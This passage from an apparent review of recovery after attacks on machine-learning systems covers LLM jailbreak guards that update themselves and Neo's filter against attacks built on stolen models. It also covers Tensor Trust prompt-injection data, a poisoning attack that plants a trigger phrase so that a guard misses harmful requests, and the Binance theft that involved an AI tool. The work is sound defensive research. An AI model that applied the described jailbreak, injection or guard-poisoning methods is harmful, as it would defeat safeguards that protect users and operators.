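One threat involved harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese. The agents worked out the rewriting rules, such as the use of archaic words, and applied them to both harmful and harmless requests. Without the harmless ones, the guard might have learned to block all classical Chinese. A typical round produces about 4,000 training examples. The agents check the labels and see whether the current guard's errors are mostly missed harmful requests or blocked harmless ones. They adjust the mix of examples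 to correct that bias, train a new version, and decide from its results whether it needs more work.

Ming and colleagues followed the guard through six updates, three for new jailbreak techniques and three for new kinds of harmful content. The guard has 1.7 billion parameters, but it did better on these threats than static guards with up to 9 billion, and it kept its general ability to screen prompts. An update took 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of staff time, whereas the manual process had taken 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over.

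This is close to what Dai and Xiang's group asked for, but a guard can keep its general ability and still lose a particular repair. Rerunning every old attack after each update, as Majumdar and Chavan propose, would reveal such a loss.

### Replacing a stolen model

Someone who steals a copy of a classifier can search for adversarial examples on their own computer without the operator noticing. These examples may still work after the operator retrains the same kind of network. Shan, Ding and colleagues designed a system called Neo for this situation in *Post-breach Recovery* (2022). They define a breach as the theft of a model from its server, even if no one has used the stolen model in an attack yet.

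Neo trains several versions of a model on the same task. Each version also trains on its own secret sets of unrelated images, one set for each label. For example, two versions might learn to label different groups of computer-generated images as "ship". The versions have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their scores differ on other inputs.

After a theft, the operator deploys a new version with a filter in front of it. The filter looks for inputs that fit a stolen version too well. If the new version gives an input x the label y, the filter computes

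Δ(x) = max over stolen versions F of [ℓ(F_new(x), y) − ℓ(F(x), y)],

where ℓ is the cross-entropy. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a frog until the stolen version is almost certain that it shows a ship. The new version may also answer "ship", but give it a probability of only 20%. The loss is then close to 0 on the stolen version and about 1.6 on the new one, so Δ is about 1.6. For ordinary images, the two losses are similar and Δ is close to 0. The operator sets a threshold for Δ that rejects a chosen share of ordinary images, 5% in the main tests.

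The filter is essential because, without it, attacks that succeeded 97.2% of the time on stolen versions still succeeded 86.6% of the time on the next version. After one theft, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks in each of four tasks, including face recognition and skin cancer classification.

Shan and colleagues also proposed a measure of recovery, the number of breaches recoverable. It counts how many thefts an operator can recover from before attacks computed on the stolen versions succeed more than 20% of the time. Neo averaged between 7.1 and 10.9, depending on the task and the attack. The researchers adapted several earlier defences for comparison, and none averaged more than 1.8. One, which trains an ensemble of models to share few weaknesses, averaged less than 1.

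A new repair keeps the earlier protection, because the filter compares every input with every stolen version. But classification gets slower with each theft. After seven thefts, a CIFAR-10 image takes 35 milliseconds instead of 5. The filter also needs the old versions on the server, so the next thief can take them all at once.

An attacker who has stolen several versions of the model can search for a change to an input that fools all of them and fits each one less closely. On CIFAR-10, Δ for such attacks fell from 1.62 after one theft to 0.60 after seven, when the filter caught only 81% of them. Shan and colleagues also tried seven attacks designed to evade Neo. The most effective reduced the number of recoverable breaches on CIFAR-10 from 7.1 to 5.4.

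This protection also affects ordinary users, because it rejects 5% of their images. Neo's CIFAR-10 versions have a clean error of about 8.6%, and counting rejected images as errors could raise that to 13.6%. An operator who rejects no ordinary images can still recover from about four thefts.

The filter protects only against attacks computed on stolen versions of the model. Shan and colleagues rely on other defences to stop attackers who find weaknesses by querying the new version. Neo also offers little to a developer who publishes a model's parameters, since attackers can download the version in use.

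### Switching to an equally accurate model

Training often produces many models that are almost equally accurate. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest keeping some of them in reserve, so that after an attack on one model the operator could switch to another without retraining. For one bank marketing dataset, they found an average of about 1.5 million small decision trees that were nearly as good as the best one.

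Switching to a second model helps only if the two models disagree on the attacked inputs. Hsu and colleagues show that the models' error rates on those inputs can't differ by more than the share of them on which the models disagree. If an attack makes the first model wrong on 56% of inputs, and the second model disagrees with it on only 10%, the second is wrong on at least 46%. In tests with decision trees on six data sets, trees that disagreed more with the attacked tree on ordinary data generally did better against the attack, though the relationship was weaker on two.

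They also tested ten image classifiers that identify animals, which averaged 97.27% accuracy on unaltered images. An ℓ∞ attack of up to 8/255 reduced the targeted model's accuracy to 43.95%, while the other nine averaged 61.68% on the same altered images. Switching to another model therefore recovered about a third of the lost accuracy. An attacker who had the new model's parameters could then target it and probably bring accuracy back down to about 43.95%, since that figure is the average over all ten models when each was the target.

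An attacker might also aim at all the models used so far. Hsu and colleagues tested up to ten small decision trees and found that an attack that had to fool every tree did less damage as the number of trees grew. This may not hold for neural networks, since in Neo's results, attacks computed on more stolen versions were harder to catch.

The operator may lose old protection by switching to a reserve model. The reserve models match the old model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, but they may be weaker against attacks that it withstood. The operator would have to test them against those attacks before switching.

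Using many models can also expose the training data, because each published model gives an attacker more clues about it. Hsu and colleagues set an example limit on how accurately an attacker could reconstruct the data from published trees. Under that limit, an operator could publish 120 trees trained on a set of diabetes records, but only two trained on COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending. An operator who published each COMPAS tree it used could therefore switch only once.

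## Does the defender learn of the breach, and who else learns?

Someone has to notice a breach before anyone can repair it. In most of the repair experiments, the defender started with a known attack or confirmed examples of one. The games that include recovery differ in what the defender sees. In Barth and colleagues' game, the defender sees every attack after it happens, while the players in FlipIt never see each other's moves. The operator of a classifier is usually between these two cases, with a full log of inputs but nothing to show which were attacks.

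### Missing labels and missing originals

When an altered image x′ arrives, the defender has only the image and the model's answer, and Dai and colleagues point out that this leaves out the correct label y and the original image x. Without y, the defender can't compute the loss ℓ(M(x′), y) that adversarial training tries to lower, or tell whether the error has passed the threshold. Without x, they can't measure how far the attack moved the model's scores. CAR avoids the problem by giving the defender the form of each new attack.

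Which errors users report depends on the application. Users see spam that reaches their inbox, but Huang and colleagues noted in 2011 that most are less likely to notice legitimate mail the filter has wrongly removed. With a filter for banned images, by contrast, someone whose holiday photo is blocked may complain, but someone who gets a banned image through has no reason to report it.

Staff could label a random sample of uploads. Suppose attackers alter one upload in 1,000 and always succeed. A daily sample of 1,000 would contain one altered image on average, and none on about 37% of days. A model with a clean error of 8.83%, like the ℓ2-trained model, would also mislabel about 88 ordinary images in the sample, give or take 9. The total number of errors would not reveal the attack, so staff would have to notice that one error was unlike the others.

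A detector could flag suspicious inputs for staff to check, but when attacks are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Shan and colleagues' filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks after one theft but also rejected 5% of ordinary images. If one upload in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 2% of the images such a filter rejected would be attacks.

Attackers can also try to fool the detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes how to bypass ten proposed detectors, many of which failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a robust detector for changes of size ε can be turned into a similarly robust classifier for changes of size ε/2. Suppose a system accepts and correctly labels an original image, and either rejects or correctly labels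 every image within ε of it. Given a copy altered by at most ε/2, one can search all images within ε/2 of that copy for one the system accepts, and use its label. The search succeeds because the original is in range, and the label is right because every image in range is within ε of the original.

This search is far too slow to use in practice, so building a detector may still be easier than building an efficient classifier. But the proof gives a way to check claims about detectors. Tramèr looked at 14 published detectors and found that the reported results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best known ones.

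Yang and colleagues use a detector to decide when to update their guard for language models. The detector flags prompts that are unusually far from the training prompts in the model's internal representation, and the guard is then trained on them. Some flagged prompts will be harmless, though, and an attack worded like an ordinary request may not be flagged. An existing guard's log of blocked prompts can also miss attacks. When Yang and colleagues disguised 100 harmful requests in three ways, LlamaGuard-8B caught 50, 20 and 12 of them, so its log would have contained only 82 of the 300 attacks.

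Dai and colleagues also suggest using a generative model to estimate the original input. If the model could turn an adversarially altered photograph of a frog back into an ordinary one, the defender would have an approximate original and a good clue to the correct label. They warn that any detector or generative model used this way would itself have to be robust or resilient.

For some tasks, the defender may do better without detection. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that, for certain generative tasks, detecting an adversarial input is strictly harder than correcting the model's output with extra computation. A defender could then correct every output, much as a FlipIt defender resets a server on a schedule.

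### Attack records in Tensor Trust

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, studied defenders who received an unusually clear signal of a breach. The defenders were players of Tensor Trust, an online game that researchers released in 2023 to study prompt injection. Each player has a virtual bank account guarded by a language model, and writes two instructions, one placed before an attacker's text and one after it. The model should reply "access granted" only to someone who enters the player's access code. An attacker who gets exactly that reply takes 5% or 10% of the balance. The account's attack history shows its owner the full text of every attack, the model's reply and whether the attack succeeded.

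The data contain 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Of these, 415,644 were attacks on other players, and 7.9% of those succeeded. The rest were tests that players ran on their own defences or in a practice area.

Chen and colleagues grouped nearly identical texts into families and counted a breach the first time a family tricked a player's model into granting access. Of the 12,531 breaches with a full week of later data, only 27% were followed by the player whose model was breached returning to the game within a week. When players did return, they changed their defence within an hour in 32% of cases and within a week in 78%. Across all 12,531 breaches, only about 21% led to a changed defence within a week, even though the game had clearly recorded every breach.

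Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway. Players changed their defence within a day after a breach only 3.3 percentage points more often than the same players did after a failed attack.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the changes worked by comparing how often attacks from the same family succeeded against the player before and after the change. To allow for attacks that were becoming less effective everywhere, they subtracted the change in that family's success rate against other players over the same periods. After this adjustment, success against the player fell by 24.5 percentage points (95% interval 13.3 to 36.2), though only 203 breaches had enough attacks before and after the change to be included. Across all breaches followed by a change within a week, the exact text that caused the breach had worked 86% of the time before the change and still worked 36% of the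 time after it.

Players could also copy the attacks they read. For each text a player received, Chen and colleagues selected up to five others that the player did not receive in the next two weeks. These had been sent in the previous 24 hours to accounts with the same model and similar balances. The researchers checked which texts the player used against someone else within a week. Comparing texts for the same player at the same moment matters because active players both receive and send more attacks.

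| Attack text | Reused within a week |
|---|---|
| Received, succeeded | 10.0% |
| Received, revealed the access code | 7.4% |
| Received, near-miss | 1.0% |
| Received, failed | 0.72% |
| Matched text, not received | 0.03% |

In a near-miss, the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued past those words, so the game scored the attack as a failure. A research assistant who didn't know the scores judged that 98% of a sample of these replies granted access at least partly. Players still reused near-misses about as rarely as other failures, which suggests that they copied attacks the game had confirmed as successful.

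Players who were already attacking others did most of the copying. Among those who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week, the reuse rate was 17.4 points higher for successful attacks than for failed ones, compared with a difference of 0.4 points among those who had made none. Texts that attackers had received before first using them accounted for 8.9% of the attacks in this part of the analysis but 23.2% of the successful ones.

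These figures come from a game played for virtual money, which rewarded players for attacking each other and used models from 2023. The operator of an image filter normally has no reason to attack other filters. Players typically repaired a defence by rewriting an instruction, which is much easier than retraining a classifier. The study is also observational, since players chose when to change their defences, and the logs don't record whether an owner opened the attack history. The 24.5-point drop is therefore evidence that people can use a record of attacks to defend themselves, but it is not a forecast for commercial systems.

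Reports of real attacks can also help attackers as well as defenders, because attackers can use a published attack while defenders are still working on a repair. Chen and colleagues propose several ways to give defenders an advantage, as hypotheses to test. A report could describe the technique but withhold the full text of the attack until the recipient has changed their defence. A tool could let owners test the attack on a revised defence without letting them copy the attack. Withholding the text might slow repairs, however, and one defender's repair doesn't protect anyone else from a copied attack.

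### Poisoning through updates

A defender who trains on observed attacks lets attackers influence the training data, because any input may become a training example. A game that includes recovery therefore needs an attacker who can poison that data as well as evade the model.

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes works this way, because the user trains the filter on messages the attacker wrote. Huang and colleagues also describe a narrower attack that blocks one particular email, such as a customer's order to a competitor. The attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in that email, so the filter learns to associate them with spam. The attack was highly effective in tests even when the attacker had only a 50% chance of guessing each word. Huang and colleagues thought people were unlikely to mislabel their own mail deliberately, but warned that a web-based mail service may have malicious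 users who do.

One of their defences tests each message before adding it to the training set. The defender trains one filter with the message and one without it, compares their accuracy on mail with known labels, and discards the message if it substantially reduces accuracy. The test rejected every dictionary message. On a training set with no attack messages, using the test raised the share of spam caught from 80% to 87% but lowered the share of legitimate mail classified correctly from 98% to 95%. The test might also reject real examples of a new attack if training on them reduces accuracy on ordinary mail, which would delay the repair.

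Their network traffic detector was vulnerable too. By adding junk traffic that increased average traffic by 10%, an attacker could raise the share of attacks the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%. The gradual attack, in which the junk grew week by week, also worked. The group substantially reduced the effect of the poisoning by replacing a calculation based on variance, which a few extreme values can distort, with one based on medians, which are much harder to shift.

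The quickest repair would come from a model that updates itself during use. Dai and colleagues suggest building on test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts to each batch of unlabelled inputs, usually to cope with natural changes such as blur or snow. Many of these methods recalculate the averages that a network uses to rescale its internal signals, so each input in a batch can affect the answers for the others.

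Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) exploited this in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* to cause errors on images the attacker had not touched. In tests on artificially degraded photographs, they put 10 malicious images in a batch of 200. In more than 92% of trials, the model then gave another image in the batch the wrong label the attacker had chosen. This held for all six adaptation methods they tested. The attack is impossible against a fixed model that classifies each image separately. With adaptation, an attacker can therefore raise the error on unaltered inputs, which δ_c limits in the game, as well as the robust error.

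Wu and colleagues assumed a powerful attacker who knows the model's parameters and can see the whole batch. Their best countermeasures relied partly on averages from the original training data. These cut the attack's success rate by about 50% for an ordinary model, but an attacker could often still succeed by adding more malicious images. A later defence, *MedBN* (2024), replaces the batch averages with medians.

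In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a weaker attacker who knows only the model's initial parameters and can't see other users' inputs. On heavily degraded CIFAR-10 images, a model that didn't adapt had an error of 43.81%. One simple adaptation method reduced this to 19.72%, but the strongest attack raised it to 73.86%, far worse than not adapting. A more cautious method had an error of 16.37% without an attack and at most 19.12% under seven attacks spread evenly over time.

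Su and colleagues found several measures that could help, including ignoring inputs the model is unsure about, averaging its parameters over many updates, and restoring some of them to their original values. These measures probably also make the model slower to learn from a new attack. Many adaptation methods may also fail to repair the model because they train it on its own guesses, so a successful attack could reinforce the wrong answer.

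Guards for language models have a similar weakness. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked Peng and colleagues' method of updating a guard from observed jailbreaks. They report that Anthropic has adopted this method as part of its safeguards. Because the method turns each jailbreak into several training examples, an attacker who tampers with a few jailbreaks can influence many examples. Poisoning 1% of the training data made the guard block 98% of harmless questions about professional law. In another test, it made the guard miss 96% of harmful requests that included a phrase the attacker had chosen.

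Screening the jailbreaks before use missed about 10% of the poisoned ones. Generating the training examples with a model that resists prompt injection worked better, reducing the share of blocked law questions from 98% to 0%. But this test used fixed attack texts, and an attacker who adapted to the defence might do better. Huang, Chang and colleagues argue that these systems can't combine fast adaptation, good performance on harmless prompts and robustness to poisoned data. The second defence's success suggests that these goals may conflict less than they argue, at least against attackers who don't adapt.

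### What the rules must say about observation

A game is useful for planning recovery only if it specifies what the defender observes and when. Suppose staff notice only 1% of successful attacks on an image filter, each independently of the others. On average, 99 attacks will succeed before staff notice one. Repairing the filter faster after that would not prevent those 99. The speed of the repair would matter much more if staff noticed most attacks immediately.

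The rules also need to specify how often reports are wrong and whether attackers can influence them. If every report is genuine, the defender should usually train on each one immediately. If some are poisoned, the defender may do better to check reports first, even though this leaves the breach open a little longer.

Who else knows about an attack affects when a company should publish it. A company that is the first to find a weakness in its model can repair the model before publishing the details. But if attackers already have the details, waiting to publish may only keep other defenders from protecting themselves.

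Dai and colleagues' two definitions cover the extremes, in which the defender receives either unlabelled inputs or a complete description of the attack. A real operator is more likely to get a complaint from a user, a handful of suspicious examples or an alert that may be false. Neither definition covers such partial or unreliable reports.

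## Can the harm done before repair be borne?

A breach lasts until someone notices it and finishes the repair. The benefit of shortening that time depends on how much harm each successful attack does. A spam message that reaches an inbox wastes a few seconds, and a thousand of them waste about a thousand times as much, so a faster repair reduces the harm. It may not help if a forged face fools the lock on a vault, because a single break-in may do all the damage at once.

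### Counting successful attacks

For harms that add up, one can compare defenders by counting successful attacks. Suppose attackers make n attempts a day. The model's error under known attacks is e, and once a year a new attack raises it to b until the defender has recovered. The number of successes in a year is then

n × [(365 − L) × e + L × b],

where L is the number of days needed to detect the new attack plus the number needed to repair the model.

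Two hypothetical defenders, A and B, each face 1,000 attempts a day. A new attack succeeds 90% of the time against both, and every attacker uses it for as long as it works.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Error under known attacks | 2% | 5% |
| Days to detect and repair | 30 | 3 |
| Successes on ordinary days | 335 × 20 = 6,700 | 362 × 50 = 18,100 |
| Successes on breach days | 30 × 900 = 27,000 | 3 × 900 = 2,700 |
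| Successes in the year | 33,700 | 20,800 |

About 60% more attacks succeed against A than against B. But if the task allows a robust error of 3% (δ_r = 0.03), A wins the single-attack game and B loses it, because the attack space contains only the known attacks.

The ranking depends on how common new attacks are. If they arrived less than about once every 26 months, A would have fewer successes than B in the long run. A would also do better if new attacks came every year but fewer than 46% of the attempts during a breach used them, perhaps because most attackers hadn't heard of the new method. But attackers who find something that works may try it more often. If attempts rose tenfold during the breach, A's total would be 276,700 and B's 45,100.

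A could match B by recovering in about 15 days instead of 30. Whether faster retraining would achieve this depends on how much of the 30 days A spends retraining. If staff need 28 days to notice the attack and two to repair the model, an instant repair would prevent only 1,760 of the 33,700 successes. The measured repairs described earlier took between a few hours and about a day, so an operator who takes a month to recover was probably unaware of the attack for most of that time.

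### When one success is ruinous

Now suppose that a single success would ruin the defender, and that only ten attempts will ever come, all independent and of known kinds. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, for A and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, for B. B's faster recovery doesn't help here because any repair would come too late, so the one-shot game correctly ranks A above B.

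If one of the ten attempts used the new attack, the chance of ruin would be about 92% for A and 94% for B, so A's lower error on known attacks would hardly help either. Reducing the error on first contact with a new attack, which Dai and colleagues limit with δ_u, would help more. If B's error under the new attack were 40% instead of 90%, its chance of ruin would fall to about 62%, which is still far too high for most purposes. An operator facing ruinous attacks needs a barrier besides the model, such as a guard at the vault.

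The guarantee for reactive security requires that no single attack be catastrophic, because a good long-run average doesn't help a defender who fails early on. Barth and colleagues have in mind intrusions such as the theft of credit card numbers, which harms a company but normally doesn't destroy it.

Many harms lie between these extremes, where a defender can absorb some successful attacks but not an unlimited number. Suppose each company can afford to compensate at most 10,000 victims of a breach. The new attack produces 27,000 victims at A and 2,700 at B, so it bankrupts A and leaves B in business. In this case, fast recovery keeps the breach from becoming catastrophic.

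### Harm that remains after the update

Updating a model changes its answers to future inputs, but it can't reverse what people or machines did because of earlier answers.

When someone steals a model, the operator can restore the service but can't regain sole possession of the model. Shan and colleagues designed Neo so that an operator could replace a stolen classifier without collecting new training data, which may be impractical. For example, one set of 10,015 skin lesion images took 20 years to assemble. After the replacement, the thief can still use the stolen classifier for its original purpose or sell it.

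Leaked information does lasting harm if it keeps its value. Suppose a prompt injection makes an assistant forward an email that contains both a password and a medical diagnosis. The user can change the password within minutes, which makes the attacker's copy worthless, but nobody can change the diagnosis. Updating the assistant may prevent another leak, but the attacker will still have the diagnosis.

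A developer who has released a model for download can publish a corrected version but can't recall the old one, so the correction helps only if users install it. A company that uses a downloaded spam filter probably will. Someone who downloaded a language model to get around its safeguards will keep the old version, and that copy will remain exploitable however quickly the developer responds.

The one-shot game describes this last situation fairly well, because nothing the developer does later affects the copies that attackers hold. If those copies could do serious harm, the developer has to consider future attacks before the release, and may have to decide not to release at all.

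### Containment before repair

An operator that controls the model can often stop the harm long before it can repair the cause. Suppose A notices the new attack after three days and takes its model offline for the remaining 27 days until it is repaired. The year's total falls from 33,700 successful attacks to 9,400, less than half of B's.

Switching the model off until it is repaired would mean 27 days without the service. A photo-sharing site can fall back on human reviewers, but a hospital that relies on a model to flag urgent scans may do more harm by switching it off than by leaving it on, particularly if the attack affects few patients. An operator can also keep the model running but limit the actions its answers can trigger. For instance, an assistant could go on reading email but need the user's approval to send any.

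An operator can also set such limits before any breach. If an assistant can pay out at most $100 without a person's approval, each successful prompt injection costs at most $100, provided the attacker can't change the limit. In the count above, every success is equally harmful, but an operator can reduce the harm per success without making the model more robust.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and one of the exchange's AI tools played a part. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) summarises the exchange's initial report.

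The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets, which hold and move its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance found the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then, the attackers had learned what the engineer's job was and who the engineer worked with (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The reset made the stolen credentials useless, but the attackers still had this information. In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and a coding test that contained malicious software.

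On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Neither account explains how the tool helped. The attackers may have tricked it with a prompt injection or used it as an employee would. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal called the victim's AI tool the one new element and said of the other steps, "None of it required a model". The case is therefore weak evidence about attacks on models, but useful evidence about how harm builds up and what an operator can do about it.

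The attackers controlled the developers' systems for nine days before the theft. On 29 October they took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. Finding them on any of those nine days could have prevented the theft, while a response that began five minutes after the first transfer would have been too late to save the XRP. Counting every day of the breach as equally harmful would obscure this difference.

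Containment was slow partly because nobody had prepared for it. An internal alert about large transfers set off an investigation, and Binance suspended customer withdrawals, but this didn't stop all of the attackers' transfers. Staff had to devise procedures to revoke the permissions the attackers had obtained. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Losses averaged about $1.6 billion an hour over that time, so a rehearsed way to revoke permissions might have saved a great deal of money.

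Segal also suggested two measures to take before a theft starts. Engineers could run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, so that malicious software never reaches their work computers. Employers could promise not to punish staff who report a suspicious job interview. Without that promise, an employee who suspects an infection has a reason to stay quiet, because reporting it would reveal that they were looking for another job. Segal had no information on whether this happened at Binance.

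### Recovering the money and paying the customers

Within hours, Binance's *Security Incident Update* promised to cover all losses from an emergency fund and the company's own money. The exchange then had two separate tasks, recovering the stolen assets and making sure customers didn't bear the loss.

Other companies had frozen about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets by 3 November. A day earlier, Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, had judged the unfrozen funds "gone for good" and put the net loss at roughly $3.8 billion. That may be too pessimistic, because the FBI later seized more than $1.2 billion, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*, though some of this may already have been frozen.

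Freezing or seizing an asset doesn't return it to its owner. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported on 22 November that the exchange would not confirm how much it had received back. The thieves had sent $149 million in bitcoin through coinjoins, which combine many people's payments to make them hard to trace. Ten days later, The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) described the return of $28 million, less than half of one percent of what was stolen, as the first major recovery.

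Customers did much better. By 31 October, according to Binance (2026), the exchange had replaced 90% of the stolen assets, using the emergency fund, its corporate treasury and part of an insurance fund for its futures business. It replaced the rest in November. But containment meant suspending withdrawals, so customers temporarily couldn't reach their money. Roberts reported that they could withdraw bitcoin and other major currencies again within two days, but Cabral (2026) reported in *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* that the freeze ended only in late November.

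Compensation worked here because bitcoins are interchangeable, so a customer whose coins were replaced lost little except time. It can't restore the privacy of someone whose diagnosis has leaked. Compensation here also required more than $6.3 billion. An exchange with smaller reserves might have collapsed after the same theft, even if it had detected and contained the attack just as quickly.

Those reserves need time to recover too. Brooks (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full*, that the emergency fund held about $500 million, half of what it should hold. Until Binance refills it, a second large theft would be harder to absorb than the first, even if the exchange has fixed every weakness the hackers used.
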